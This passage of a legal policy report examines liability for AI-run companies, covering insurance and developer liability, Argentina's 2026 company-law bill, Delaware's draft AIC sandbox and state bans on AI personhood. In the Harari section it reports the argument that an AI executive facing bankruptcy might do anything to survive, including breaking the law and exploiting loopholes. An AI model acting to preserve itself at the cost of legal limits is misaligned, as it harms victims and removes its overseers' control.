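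The split also reduces how much the owner will spend on safety. A precaution that halved the risk would prevent $50,000 of expected harm a year, but it would save the owner of the single company only $5,000 a year in expected payments, and the owner of the twenty companies only $250. If the owner of the twenty companies cared only about those payments, they would refuse to spend $300 a year on the precaution. This overstates the problem for established businesses, whose owners also worry about their reputations and future profits. It is more realistic for an anonymous owner who can open another company the next day.

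The result depends on the harm striking only one company. If the same $10 million of harm were spread evenly over all twenty, each would pay its $50,000 and the victims would receive $1 million, as they would from the single company. Zucca thinks this kind of shared failure is also typical of AI, because many companies may run on the same model and one defect could affect them all. Splitting then makes less difference to the victims, but the companies cannot cover one another's losses because they all fail together.

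### Which remedies work

Minimum capital, the obvious remedy, is weak if the law sets it company by company. If the requirement depends on a company's size, twenty small companies need no more capital in total than one large one. A flat minimum would make splitting a business expensive, but one high enough to cover a $10 million accident would also exclude most harmless businesses. The capital rule in Delaware's draft law for AI-run companies faces this problem.

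Compulsory insurance works better against splitting. If each of the twenty companies must carry $10 million of cover and has a 0.05% chance of causing the harm, a fair premium is $5,000 per company. The total is $100,000, the same as for a single company, so the owner gains nothing by splitting. The victims are paid in full, and the owner has a reason to take precautions if the insurer can observe them and lower the premium in response.

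Insurance is less dependable if thousands of policyholders use the same model, because insurers normally rely on most customers having no accident in a given year. European rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200 (a 99.5% standard). A defect with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing losses everywhere at once could fall outside that standard. Zucca finds that such rules can provide almost no reward for preventing rare, shared failures.

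One form of owner liability, recommended by Zucca, adds up liability across companies under common control, which would undo the split. In the example, the victims could again reach the full $1 million but would still be $9 million short. To recover more, they would have to identify the owner and persuade a court to disregard the companies' separate personality. Owner liability does not work against Bayern's memberless company, which has no owner.

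Developer liability is the most promising remedy for shared defects, because a developer can correct a fault once for every company that uses its model. Zucca compares the present arrangement to a securitisation, in which a lender packages loans and sells the risk to investors. The developer resembles the lender, while the victims bear a risk they never agreed to and cannot price. Securitisation rules typically make the lender keep at least 5% of the risk, but Zucca argues that a model developer would need to bear nearly all of the loss that the companies using the model cannot pay. In the example, that loss is $9.95 million after the split, and 5% of it would be less than $500,000.

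The developer must also be able to pay, so Zucca would require capital for this purpose. If nobody can observe the developer's safety work, the developer should bear the full harm from its defects, including the part that the companies could pay. This rule would not cover harm from an owner's reckless use of a sound model, and claimants may not be able to reach a developer who is in another country or has given the model away.

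Insurance is the easiest of these remedies for one jurisdiction to apply to companies formed elsewhere, and shipping again provides a precedent. Under an international convention on oil pollution, member states must require large oil tankers entering their ports to carry insurance, whatever flag they fly, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. A country could require insurance from anyone who operates delivery robots on its streets. After *Inspire Art*, such a rule would be easier to defend in the EU than one aimed at foreign companies, because it would apply to local businesses too. The rule would be harder to enforce against a company that sold only online services, unless banks or payment firms had to ask for proof of insurance.

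## Argentina's bill for companies run by AI

In early June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, wrote an article in the *Financial Times* inviting AI businesses to his country. According to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, he planned to leave AI unregulated, keep taxes competitive, and create a legal category called the "non-human corporation". AI agents or robots would operate these companies, which could have human shareholders but would not need any. The companies would have limited liability, which Milei called "a precondition for their existence", according to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Milei, the Tech Bros and AI Dreams*.

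Milei's model was the Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, which he credited with introducing limited liability to the world. RealClearWorld's *Milei's AI Gamble* (2026) quotes his hope that Buenos Aires would be for AI "what Amsterdam was for the age of sail". He was openly competing for corporate charters, though more to attract investment than to collect registration fees as Delaware does.

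Milei had sent Congress the bill on 29 May, before the article appeared. It would replace the general companies law, which dates from 1972. Most of the bill is unrelated to AI. Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a law firm's summary, describes digital signatures for forming companies, wider use of single-member companies, and the abolition of several kinds of partnership. The controversial parts cover a new company type for DAOs and "automated companies", which Buenos Aires Times' *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari* (2026) describes as able to operate without human employees.

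### How the bill differed from the article

Perfil's *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026) quotes Daniel Vítolo, a former head of Argentina's companies registry, as saying that the media coverage went further than the bill and that AI was still not a subject of law in Argentina.

Some of the headlines support him. iProfesional's *Habilitarían empresas manejadas por inteligencia artificial y sin empleados* (2026) described companies without employees, while Perfil's *El Senado debate la nueva ley que permitirá crear empresas sin humanos* (2026) described companies without humans. These are very different, since many holding companies have no employees but still have directors, owners and somebody to sue.

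The DAO provisions, Articles 258 to 265, keep people in the most important roles. Software on a blockchain can run the company's operations, but Article 260 requires human administrators, whose appointment and departure go on the public register. The owners hold tokens instead of shares, and the founding document has to explain how the software restricts buying and transferring tokens to members whose identity the company has already checked. Where anti-money-laundering rules apply, the company also needs a human compliance officer (The Next Web, *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, 2026).

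If the software harms somebody, the company's assets are the main source of compensation. Administrators are liable for harm they cause deliberately, by abusing their powers, or by breaking the law or the company's rules. The promoter, who signs the founding document, shares liability for obligations from the company's formation. That liability ends when the company is registered, so someone the software harms two years later cannot seek compensation from the promoter.

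The bill also requires a DAO to dissolve if a change to its software removes the means of identifying members. The memberless company that Bayern describes would not qualify. The nearest precedent is the Marshall Islands' statute, which also requires identifiable people.

The provisions on automated companies were looser. According to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026), a company could use AI to carry out functions and make administrative decisions, and much of the debate was about whether it could run almost entirely by itself. The Next Web cites legal commentary that a director who configured or supervised an AI system would remain answerable for its actions, but this protects claimants only if the company has such a director. The human owner might also be hard to reach. The bill would let one single-member company own another, so several companies could stand between the owner and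 the business the AI runs.

| | Milei's article | DAO in the bill | Automated company after the August change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who manages it | AI agents or robots | Software, with human administrators | Automated systems, with at least one human or juristic person able to control them |
| Who owns it | Anyone, with human shareholders optional | Identified token holders | No change announced |
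| Who answers for it | The company, with limited liability | The company, and administrators for their own misconduct | The company, and a responsible human or juristic person |

None of these versions makes an AI system a legal person. The company is the legal person, as it would be under human management, and the AI exercises some of the company's powers, such as making contracts. Vítolo played down the bill, but his own proposal went further on this point, because he wanted to give AI itself legal personality in order to regulate it.

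### Harari's objection

The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied to Milei in the *Financial Times* on 8 June. La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa* (2026) quotes the reply at length. In January, Harari had warned the World Economic Forum that governments might one day grant legal personhood to AI models, but he had not expected this to happen four months later.

Harari describes legal personhood as an all-purpose key to the financial, economic and political systems. A company can own assets, hire people, trade abroad, sue, and presumably donate to political campaigns. If AI agents made all its decisions, it could do these things without any human taking part or bearing responsibility. He expects such companies to become expert at regulatory arbitrage and finding loopholes.

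Companies run by AI would also be harder to deter from crime. Human chief executives worry about their company going bankrupt, but they worry more about spending ten years in prison. An AI chief executive cannot go to prison, but bankruptcy would be its equivalent of death, and Harari thinks it might do anything to avoid that.

Harari also used the Dutch comparison against Milei. The people most affected by the East India Company lived in Jayakarta, in what is now Indonesia. The company captured and burned the port in 1619, built Batavia in its place, and ran an empire from there for its shareholders. Harari warned that a country that granted personhood to AI risked becoming an "AI-state" governed in effect by non-human corporations, and that Buenos Aires might become the new Batavia instead of the new Amsterdam.

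### Milei's reply

Milei answered on 18 June in an official communiqué, Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). He argued that if AI-run firms are riskier than others, "the case for legal personality becomes stronger, not weaker", because people then have more need to know which assets back an activity. He said that if an AI cheated him, he would rather have a company's net worth to claim against than no protection.

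But victims usually have some protection even without a company, because whoever runs the business is normally liable for all its debts. Lido DAO's investors were taken to court on that basis. A company helps the victim if nobody can find the owner, or if the company has more money than the owner does. In other cases limited liability mainly helps the owner, and Milei's reply does not mention any minimum capital or compulsory insurance to guarantee that the company could pay.

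Milei thought Harari had contradicted himself about prison. He argued that if bankruptcy is death to an AI, an AI has more to lose than a human executive and should be more careful to obey the law. He thought AI firms would probably be more risk-averse than human ones, and cited an Isaac Asimov story about a scrupulously honest politician suspected of being a robot.

Fear of bankruptcy gives a company with plenty of money good reason to avoid lawsuits, while a company that is about to fail loses little by gambling or breaking the law to save itself. Human managers face the same temptation, but they can go to prison. Harari and Milei also both assume that an AI system would treat the end of a company as its own end. But the same model might be running a thousand other companies, and could run a new one the next day.

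Under the bill, a court could still punish a DAO's human administrator. For DAOs at least, that is a better answer to Harari's point about prison than Milei's, which was only that autonomous firms would face the same penalties as companies whose human managers do wrong. The bill would still leave a gap, because an administrator who did not understand what the software was doing may not have committed a crime.

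Milei said less about access to politics. He argued that companies have to compete with one another and that only governments hold a monopoly of power. He also argued that AI would probably lead to more small firms instead of a few dominant ones. Many small firms would make an AI-state less likely, but they would worsen Zucca's problem of risky businesses split among thinly funded companies. A legislature could forbid AI-run companies to make campaign donations.

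Milei was right that the Dutch East India Company is a poor guide to what an ordinary company could do, because the state had given it powers including governing territory, using military force and making treaties. But he had chosen the comparison himself, and the same difference also makes it a weaker argument for limited liability.

### The Senate hearings

The Senate's General Legislation Committee, chaired by Nadia Márquez of Milei's party, opened its hearings on 24 June. *El Senado inició el tratamiento sobre la Ley General de Sociedades* (Senado de la Nación) reports that Alejandro Ramírez, the head of the companies registry, told senators that the bill brought new technology into company law without changing civil or criminal liability. Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister behind the bill, said that a country that aspires to lead must bring these technologies into its law.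 *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (Ybarra, 2026) also quotes him as saying that there was no reason to think nonhuman companies would be less safe.

Senators were not ready to approve the bill. Muñoz (2026), in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, writes that the meeting ended without a committee report and that the bill had raised objections about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. The opposition wanted guarantees that someone would be responsible for an automated company and that its actions could be traced.

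The committee had expected to continue the following week, but the next hearing was not held until 11 August. The headline of Ybarra's *Senado* (2026) described the governing party as taking the bill out of the freezer. Twelve witnesses spoke at the hearing, and Senado de la Nación's *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento sobre la Ley General* summarises some of their arguments.

Ricardo Nissen, a specialist in company law, agreed that the old law needed changing but strongly opposed the bill. He said its only use was to limit business owners' liability so that they would not answer for anything. His complaint applied to the whole reform, and he would have had much the same reason to object if the bill had covered only companies managed by people.

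Matías Álvarez, who heads the government's anti-money-laundering agency, said the bill preserved and strengthened existing safeguards. He was defending his own government's bill, but the DAO provisions partly support his claim, since they require identified members. The provisions are weaker on inspection. The authorities can ask a DAO for information about how its technology works, but they need a court order to see parts of the software that intellectual property or trade secret law protects, and an investigator may want to see those parts.

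The jobs objection has less to do with the bill, because Argentine companies can already replace staff with software and could still do so if Congress rejected the new forms. A special company type might speed this up by attracting businesses that never intended to hire anyone, but those businesses would not be laying off Argentine workers.

Sebastián Heredia Querro, a lawyer and technology entrepreneur, told the committee that entrepreneurs were leaving Argentina because laws such as Delaware's suited them better, and that more would leave unless Argentina adopted similar rules. Shipan and Volden's competition mechanism predicts this sort of argument. But the argument supports modern company law in general much better than it supports companies without humans, because Delaware built its lead with ordinary corporations and LLCs.

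### The August change

The government conceded the main point at the next hearing, held on 19 August according to La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026). Patricia Bullrich, who leads Milei's party in the Senate, announced that automated companies would need a responsible person. El Día concluded that this ruled out companies with no human participation.

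Bullrich's explanation left open whether a human being must be responsible for the company. She spoke of *responsables físicos*, or responsible human beings, but El Día also reports her as saying that the management body should include at least one juristic person with the competence to control the automated systems, and that the responsible person could be human or juristic. If a company can fill the role, an AI-run company's responsible person might be another company that has no money, or even one that is also run by AI. A claimant would then have to trace responsibility through the chain of companies to a human being.

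The change might even weaken the bill for DAOs. Article 260 of the original text required them to have human administrators, and if the new rule replaced it, a company could do that job. A stricter text would require a human being at the end of the chain and ensure that this person, or an insurer, could pay.

The wording also has to define "responsible." If the responsible person must approve every important decision, an automated company hardly differs from an ordinary company that uses AI. If they only have to be able to stop the system and answer for its debts, AI could still run the business, and Argentina would be offering something new.

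### Stalled or narrowed

On 20 August the bill was still in committee, with several more weeks of debate planned. There is no sign that the committee or the full Senate had voted on it by early December. It has not expired, because Argentine bills normally lapse only if neither chamber passes them in the parliamentary year they are introduced or the next one. Milei can put it on the agenda if he calls a summer session of Congress.

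The August change looks more like a narrowing of the bill than a stall. Bullrich said her party was working on it with some other blocs, and Milei's party needs those blocs' votes because it has no Senate majority. A separate bill in the lower house, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies and DAOs, but has "human responsibility" in its title. So at least some legislators outside the Senate committee were willing to accept the new forms if a person answered for them.

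Wyoming made a similar concession in 2022, when it stopped letting smart contracts manage a company alone, and its DAO statute survived. But Wyoming was amending an existing law, while Milei's government made its concession before winning any vote. The months without a vote since August are better evidence of stalling than the concession is, but they do not show that senators object to AI-run companies. Only eight articles of the bill deal with DAOs. The bill would rewrite all of company law, and disputes over shareholders, registries or limited liability could delay it just as easily.

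## Delaware's draft law for companies run by AI

Delaware officials have drafted a law for a new kind of company, the artificial intelligence company or AIC, which would have one owner and an AI agent as its manager. The draft would admit AICs one at a time to a "regulatory sandbox", a test programme in which a government relaxes some rules for selected businesses and monitors the results. Argentina's bill, by contrast, would offer its new company types to anyone who registers. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported on 19 November 2026 that nobody had yet introduced the draft in the General Assembly, the state legislature. Lawmakers return in January.

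### From a resolution to an announcement

The plan dates from July 2025, when House Joint Resolution 7 directed the state's AI Commission to draft legislation by January 2026. The state's press release, *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (Delaware News, 2025), described the resolution as only a pathway, which "requires actual legislation to become reality".

The commission chose corporate governance as the first subject to explore. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, the Secretary of State, whose department registers companies, told the commission that the steps in Delaware's rules that require a human would probably prevent an AI agent from starting an LLC. She asked whether the state should allow it, but said "we have way more questions than any kind of answer", according to the trade magazine Government Technology. The *Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission Annual Report 2025*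 (2025) describes a sandbox subcommittee led by Patrick Callahan and a separate working group set up by Patibanda-Sanchez.

In April 2026 the investor Mark Cuban posted that an American state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a stablecoin, a kind of digital currency. Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the sandbox plan, Spotlight Delaware reported. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer in Wilmington, was the draft law's main drafter. The 36-page text, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June 2026, five months after the original deadline.

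The national announcement came on 14 July in a *Fortune* article by Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. John Nay is the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, which encodes laws and regulations into AI systems. The article described a public-private partnership, led by Norm Ai, to develop the framework for working with industry.

### Admission to the test

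Only an entity formed under Delaware law could apply, so anyone who wanted to own an AIC would first have to form an ordinary company. The applicant would describe the business it wanted to test, the risks to customers and outsiders, and its plan for closing the business. It would have to prove that both it and the future AIC had enough capital, and swear that it had the technical means to shut off the AI agent.

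The Secretary of State would check the application within ten business days and make a recommendation. A committee would then decide, normally within 30 days of the filing. It would have ten voting members:

- the Secretary of State, who would chair it
- Delaware's Chief Justice
- the Attorney General
- the head of the AI Commission
- two lawyers and two AI specialists, whom the governor would appoint
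- two people whom the Secretary of State would appoint

Four legislators would also attend but could not vote. Nobody could appeal the committee's decision to admit or refuse an applicant. The Chief Justice's seat is awkward because disputes over an AIC's transactions would go to the Court of Chancery, and the Chief Justice leads the Delaware Supreme Court, which hears appeals from it.

Applicants could ask for exemptions from any Delaware statute, regulation or licensing requirement, but the agency responsible for a rule could veto an exemption from it. Criminal and consumer protection law would always apply, and participants could still be sued for damages. Callahan told Spotlight Delaware that he did not know which exemptions companies would want and that "we'll find out when people apply".

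Before dealing with anyone, an AIC would have to disclose who owns it, when the test ends, and where to complain, and state that Delaware does not endorse it. A business that dealt with the AIC after receiving this notice would be agreeing to bring any dispute over the transaction in the Court of Chancery, even if the business was in California.

Read literally, the draft also bars an AIC from testing its business with individuals. An AIC may test only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, and its definition of "entity" excludes individuals. An AIC could therefore supply a shop but not sell to the shop's customers. The drafters may not have intended this, since the required notice to counterparties includes instructions for reporting consumer protection problems.

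### What the AI agent could do

The General Assembly's draft defines an AI agent as software that perceives its environment, makes autonomous decisions and pursues predetermined goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". As manager, the agent would run the business day to day. The AIC could own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued, and it could have any lawful purpose except banking. Zeberkiewicz said "fair enough" when asked whether that would include running a small nuclear power plant, but doubted that any company would try it. A nuclear operator would still need a federal licence, because Delaware can waive only its own rules.

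As in Argentina's bill, the legal person would be the company, not the AI agent.

Section 81-702 allows only the owner to bring a case in the AIC's name to enforce its rights. An agent could presumably prepare the papers, but a human being or an ordinary company would have to decide to sue. This is a smaller role for the agent than supporters have suggested. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could file and defend lawsuits, and Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that an AIC could sue at the agent's direction.

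One of the draft's better ideas makes it easier to prove what software knew or intended, as many legal claims require. Courts would presume that an AI agent knows any fact it holds or can derive from its training, and that the AIC knows it too. They would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent human being would have foreseen. A cheated supplier would therefore not have to prove that a language model has a mind. The AIC could try to rebut these presumptions, but the draft does not specify what evidence would be enough.

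Suppliers would have less protection if the agent went beyond the company's stated purpose. An AIC would have powers only within that purpose, and the law would treat outsiders as knowing everything in its public filings. To get out of a contract, an AIC might therefore argue that the supplier should have known the agent could not make it. The Innovation Attorney, a legal newsletter, points out that the duties to hold capital, keep a log and disclose the test do not settle whether a particular contract binds the company. A court would probably apply the general law of agency, since the draft relies on existing legal principles to fill its gaps.

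### The single member and the capital rule

Every AIC would have exactly one owner, called its member, which could be a human or a Delaware corporation, LLC, limited partnership or statutory trust. Only entities could apply during the test, so human ownership seems to be meant for later.

An AIC would dissolve as soon as it had no member, and one AIC could not be the member of another. These rules exclude Bayern's memberless company and his pair of companies that own each other. They do not exclude a chain in which an AIC owns an ordinary LLC and the LLC owns a second AIC, although the committee could refuse to admit such a chain. As in Argentina's August proposal, the responsible party could be a company. The member would have to give the AIC's registered agent the name of a human representative, but that person would be a contact and would not owe the AIC's debts.

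The member would owe the AIC duties of loyalty and care and would have to document its own actions. It would also have to summarise the AI agent's structure, abilities and training in the operating agreement. If the AIC lost its agent, the member would have 30 days to find a replacement and would run the business in the meantime.

The member's most important duty would be to keep the AIC "adequately capitalized". An AIC would have to meet five conditions:

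1. It can continue as a going concern.
2. It has sufficient capital for its business.
3. It can pay its debts as they fall due.
4. Its total assets exceed its liabilities plus a minimum capital amount.
5. Its cash and short-term securities at least equal that minimum.

If the minimum were $100,000 and the AIC owed $400,000, it would need more than $500,000 in assets, including $100,000 in cash or similar securities. But the draft leaves the minimum to the Secretary of State, without any formula or any instruction to set it higher for riskier businesses. The draft also does not explain what makes capital "sufficient". It does not require liability insurance, though the committee could make that a condition of admission. How well the capital rule would protect claimants therefore depends mostly on decisions that nobody has made yet, and a low minimum would do little about thinly funded companies.

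The duty to add capital later could matter more than the initial amount. The member must make additional contributions "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and a creditor may enforce that duty. Suppose an AIC with $1 million in assets causes $10 million of harm. Its liabilities now exceed its assets, so it is no longer adequately capitalised, and the victim could argue that the member must make up the difference. If that argument succeeded, limited liability would give the member little protection.

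Another provision makes the AIC's debts solely its own, and the member can dissolve the AIC at any time. The draft does not explain how these rules interact, or whether dissolution would end the duty to contribute. A judge would probably hesitate to read the draft as removing the liability shield, which is the main reason to form an AIC. But the wording gives claimants a serious argument, and legislators could settle the point with one more sentence.

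### When the member would lose protection

If an AIC had adequate capital when it caused the harm, a claimant could not hold the member liable merely by arguing that the company was the member's agent or instrument. If its capital was inadequate, the claimant could make that argument but would still have to prove it. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe failure to capitalise the company as an exception to the member's liability shield, which is simpler and harsher than the draft's text.

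Even with adequate capital, the member would be liable for using the AIC to commit fraud or a "willful violation of law". "Willful" here covers even someone who should have known that the conduct was of a prohibited kind. The member would also be liable for letting the AIC do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose. Members could still be liable under other law for their own conduct, such as carelessly configuring the agent.

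These terms are in some ways stricter than ordinary company law, since Delaware requires no minimum capital for an LLC. The shield would most benefit a member who funded the AIC properly, kept it within its purpose and had no reason to expect the harm. Typically, this would be a case where an AI agent made an unforeseeable but very expensive mistake. The victim could then recover only from the AIC's assets, unless a court accepted the argument about additional capital.

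### How a company would leave or be shut down

A test could last at most 24 months from the date the AIC received its registration number. The programme would close 30 months after it started, so an AIC that registered more than six months in would presumably get less than the full 24 months.

| What ends the test or the company | Who decides | Possible appeal |
|---|---|---|
| The test period runs out | The law sets the limit | None |
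| The member wants to stop | The member | None needed |
| The AIC has no member | Dissolution is automatic | None |
| A suspected breach of the law, the approved plan or public policy | The Secretary of State | To the committee only |
| Too little capital, no AI agent for 30 days, unlawful activity, or business outside the AIC's purpose | The Court of Chancery, if a creditor, the Secretary or the Attorney General applies | To a higher court |

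The Secretary of State would have broad emergency power to end the test and order the AIC dissolved immediately on "reasonable grounds" to suspect a breach. The company could appeal only to the committee that the Secretary chairs, and no court could review the committee's decision under the usual rules for state agencies. This would let the state act quickly against a dangerous agent but leave a participant with little recourse against a mistaken order.

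A participant whose test period expired would have to stop offering the product and make sure someone carried out any continuing obligations. But the draft does not expressly require the AIC itself to dissolve, and another section gives AICs perpetual duration. The Act would expire 36 months after enactment, and the draft has no provision for an AIC that still existed then.

### Which records the public could see

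The AI agent would have to document "any action" in a signed record, but the draft does not define "action". A purchase order clearly counts, but it is unclear whether each of the thousands of automated queries an agent might send in an hour would too. The agent would not have to record its reasons for any of them. The test programme's own rules are broader, covering records that include all the agent's inputs and outputs.

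Participants would have to keep these records for two years after leaving the programme. However, some people could sue a dissolved AIC for up to three years after it published notice of its dissolution. A claimant who sued in the third year might find that the AIC had lawfully deleted the evidence.

The certificate forming the AIC would be public, including its purpose and the member's name. Delaware's Freedom of Information Act would not apply to records that a company submitted to the Secretary or the committee, including applications, test results and reports of harmful incidents. State and federal agencies, some foreign regulators and grand juries could receive these records, but journalists and customers could not demand them. The draft also does not require the committee to publish its orders, so the public might not learn which rules it had waived.

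Some secrecy is reasonable, since companies would hand over trade secrets and security plans. The public could still learn what went wrong from an incident report that omits those details.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that the programme would give legislators "a full record for deciding how to legislate". The timetable makes this doubtful. The committee may publish interim reports but need not, and its final report is due within six months of the end of the last test. If the programme started six months after enactment, the last test could end on the day the Act expired. In that case, legislators would have to decide whether to extend the Act before seeing the final report. The four legislators on the committee would know more, but they would have to keep participants' records confidential.

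### The partnership with Norm Ai

Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, raised the concern that the official who would run the programme wrote the plan with the founder of the firm building it. The problem goes beyond co-authorship because, under the draft, Patibanda-Sanchez's office would recommend applicants, set the minimum capital and be able to close companies. Norm Ai, valued at $1.2 billion in June 2026 according to The Innovation Attorney, could sell compliance software to the companies the office supervised. The draft would not stop Norm Ai from applying to own an AIC through a Delaware company.

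It is unclear how much Norm Ai influenced the text. The Innovation Attorney says the statute was drafted alongside the company, but Spotlight Delaware names only Zeberkiewicz as principal drafter, and Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez mention only a framework for industry engagement. WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea* reports that the Department of State declined to tell reporters whether the state was paying Norm Ai or what written agreements the two had.

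Companies often help draft company law, as Hamilton Brothers' advisers did with the LLC. A firm that builds compliance systems may also know more about them than state officials do. But the LLC's drafters were not partners of the official who would decide which companies could use it. Publishing the agreement and barring Norm Ai from applying would remove much of the suspicion.

### A defined target or an outsourced liability

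Nay's case for the AIC goes back to "Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law", an essay he co-wrote for *Science* in 2023. It argued, much like Bayern, that the law of several states does not clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company without human control. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez conclude that a ban would fail and that the law should instead give AI agents a recognised legal form. Claimants would then know whom to sue, and regulators would have a log to inspect. If no American state offers this form, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez expect the activity to move offshore, beyond the reach of any court.

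Werbach argues more generally in *Agents, Inc* that existing law cannot work properly unless claimants can identify a responsible actor, trace the cause of the harm and find money to pay for it. An AIC would at least supply a named member, a log and some capital.

Supporters also have commercial reasons. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, told WHYY that the state would be "irresponsible to ignore" AI-run companies because so many businesses register there. Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that a new entity could be a "huge benefit" to state revenue, about a third of which already comes from companies. An AIC would pay $1,000 a year, more than twice the annual tax on an LLC. Because the draft imposes a tax, three-fifths of the members of each house must vote for it to pass.

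David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the idea "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Nay's own essay supports his first point. If an AI agent can already run an LLC, nobody needs an AIC to let it do so. In San Francisco, an agent named Luna has been running a shop since April 2026, choosing stock, setting prices and hiring staff, without a special statute. Callahan's example doesn't show a need for the AIC either. He told the committee that Morgan Stanley already gives AI agents access to stock trading platforms and that nobody is clearly accountable when things go wrong, but a claimant could easily find a bank that large.

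An AIC would be more useful where the operator is hard to find or has no money. But joining the programme is voluntary, and an anonymous operator would be unlikely to apply to a committee that asks for names, criminal records and proof of capital. The programme would mostly attract respectable companies that want exemptions or more legal certainty. It could still produce useful evidence about how agents behave, but little about the operators who worry Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez most.

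Patibanda-Sanchez rejects the charge of outsourcing liability. "We're trying to define where exactly liability lands," she told Bloomberg Law. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that companies would join to test an autonomous entity with a liability shield. Both descriptions fit the draft, because placing liability on the AIC takes it off the member. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the shield looked too generous and lacked a developed justification, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

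Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia objects that there is "no overarching regulatory plan" for the harm these companies could cause. His objection is too harsh on prevention, since the state could exclude risky businesses and stop an AIC immediately. He is largely right about compensation. The draft has no victims' fund, and a bystander injured by an AIC would have received no notice and would not have chosen to deal with it.

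### Comer's letter

On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer asking for documents about the plan, including details of safety assessments and industry involvement. He warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. According to Le Fil IA's *Pas d'humain aux commandes* (2026), a summary of Ars Technica's report, Comer argued that AICs would help human owners escape responsibility for reckless AI. He also feared that companies were using state initiatives to shape regulation against their competitors.

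Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter, and no fuller reply had become public by early December. Comer may not be able to insist on one, because Democrats won the House in November. *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records* (Sprunt, 2026) identifies Robert Garcia as the committee's incoming chair. Garcia's first announced priority is investigating associates of President Trump. He could continue the Delaware inquiry, but nothing suggests he plans to.

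Comer's questions about safety and Norm Ai are reasonable whoever asks them, and Delaware legislators could put them to Patibanda-Sanchez in January. Comer's threat of federal legislation matters because Congress can override Delaware's company law, which no other state can do, so even a small test could provoke a national rule.

### Whether a test would keep the AIC in Delaware

The test would limit how many AICs reached other states, because each would need the committee's approval and its permission to operate would expire within two years. The draft describes the programme as giving access to "the market in this State", but it does not require an AIC's counterparties to be in Delaware. An AIC that sold software online could therefore have customers across the country on its first day.

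Delaware's exemptions would not protect such a company from California's licensing rules. The liability shield could still apply in other states, because the draft applies Delaware law to the member's liability and courts there would usually do the same. The committee could also agree with other states or countries to let AICs operate there and to recognise those jurisdictions' companies in Delaware's programme. A few such agreements could extend the test to other jurisdictions before it had produced any results.

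The limits are also meant to be temporary. Patibanda-Sanchez has said she wants to move the AIC Act "out of the sandbox" and make it permanent law if the test goes well. The drafters have prepared for this by putting the AIC in a separate chapter that reads like a complete company statute. One section cancels any AIC that has not paid its annual tax for three years, even though the test lasts only two. If legislators made that chapter permanent without the programme, AICs would keep the shield but would no longer need the committee's approval or face a time limit.

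A test in Delaware also cannot stop another state from copying the chapter immediately. Tennessee and the Marshall Islands borrowed Wyoming's wording for DAOs when hardly any DAOs were using it. A rival that wanted the registrations could copy the AIC and leave out the supervision. More cautious legislators might wait for the results, but they would have the full statute and, under the draft's secrecy rules, might see no incident reports until the final report came out.

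## State laws that rule out AI personhood in advance

Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws that exclude AI from legal personhood, although no American state had granted it. Legislators in eight other states have introduced similar bills. These laws spread much as grants do. Legislators copied one another's wording, and some sponsors were reacting to news of a river or an ape that had gained rights on another continent.

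### Two prohibitions and two definitions

| State and year | Legal method | What it excludes besides AI | House vote | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2022 | Prohibits granting personhood | Natural features, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects | 50–17 | 30–5 |
| North Dakota, 2023 | Narrows the definition of "person" | Natural features, animals, inanimate objects | 85–5 | 47–0 |
| Utah, 2024 | Prohibits granting or recognising personhood | Ten categories, including land, plants and weather | 58–11 | 19–6 |
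| Tennessee, 2026 | Narrows the definition of "person" | Algorithms, software, hardware and machines | 93–2 | 26–6 |

Section 5-346 of Idaho's code includes AI among the things that "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022) records that the governor signed the law on 31 March 2022 and that it took effect on 1 July. The section's second sentence protects existing companies, but its wording leaves unclear how Idaho would treat a company managed by AI.

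Utah's prohibition is more thorough. Under the Utah Code, no governmental entity may "grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" anything in eleven listed categories. Governmental entities include courts, the legislature, local councils, and agencies that make rules or decide cases. "Legal personhood" covers the rights and obligations of human beings and of other legal persons, so a Utah city could not give an AI system even the limited status of a company. The ban is a weak constraint on the legislature itself, because a later legislature could repeal the law by an ordinary vote.

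It is less clear whether Utah's law forbids giving a single right to something on its list. One senator who supported the bill suggested that the legislature could still give the Great Salt Lake a right to function without making it a person. Under Kurki's Bundle Theory, no fixed number of rights makes something a person, so a court would have to decide where personhood begins.

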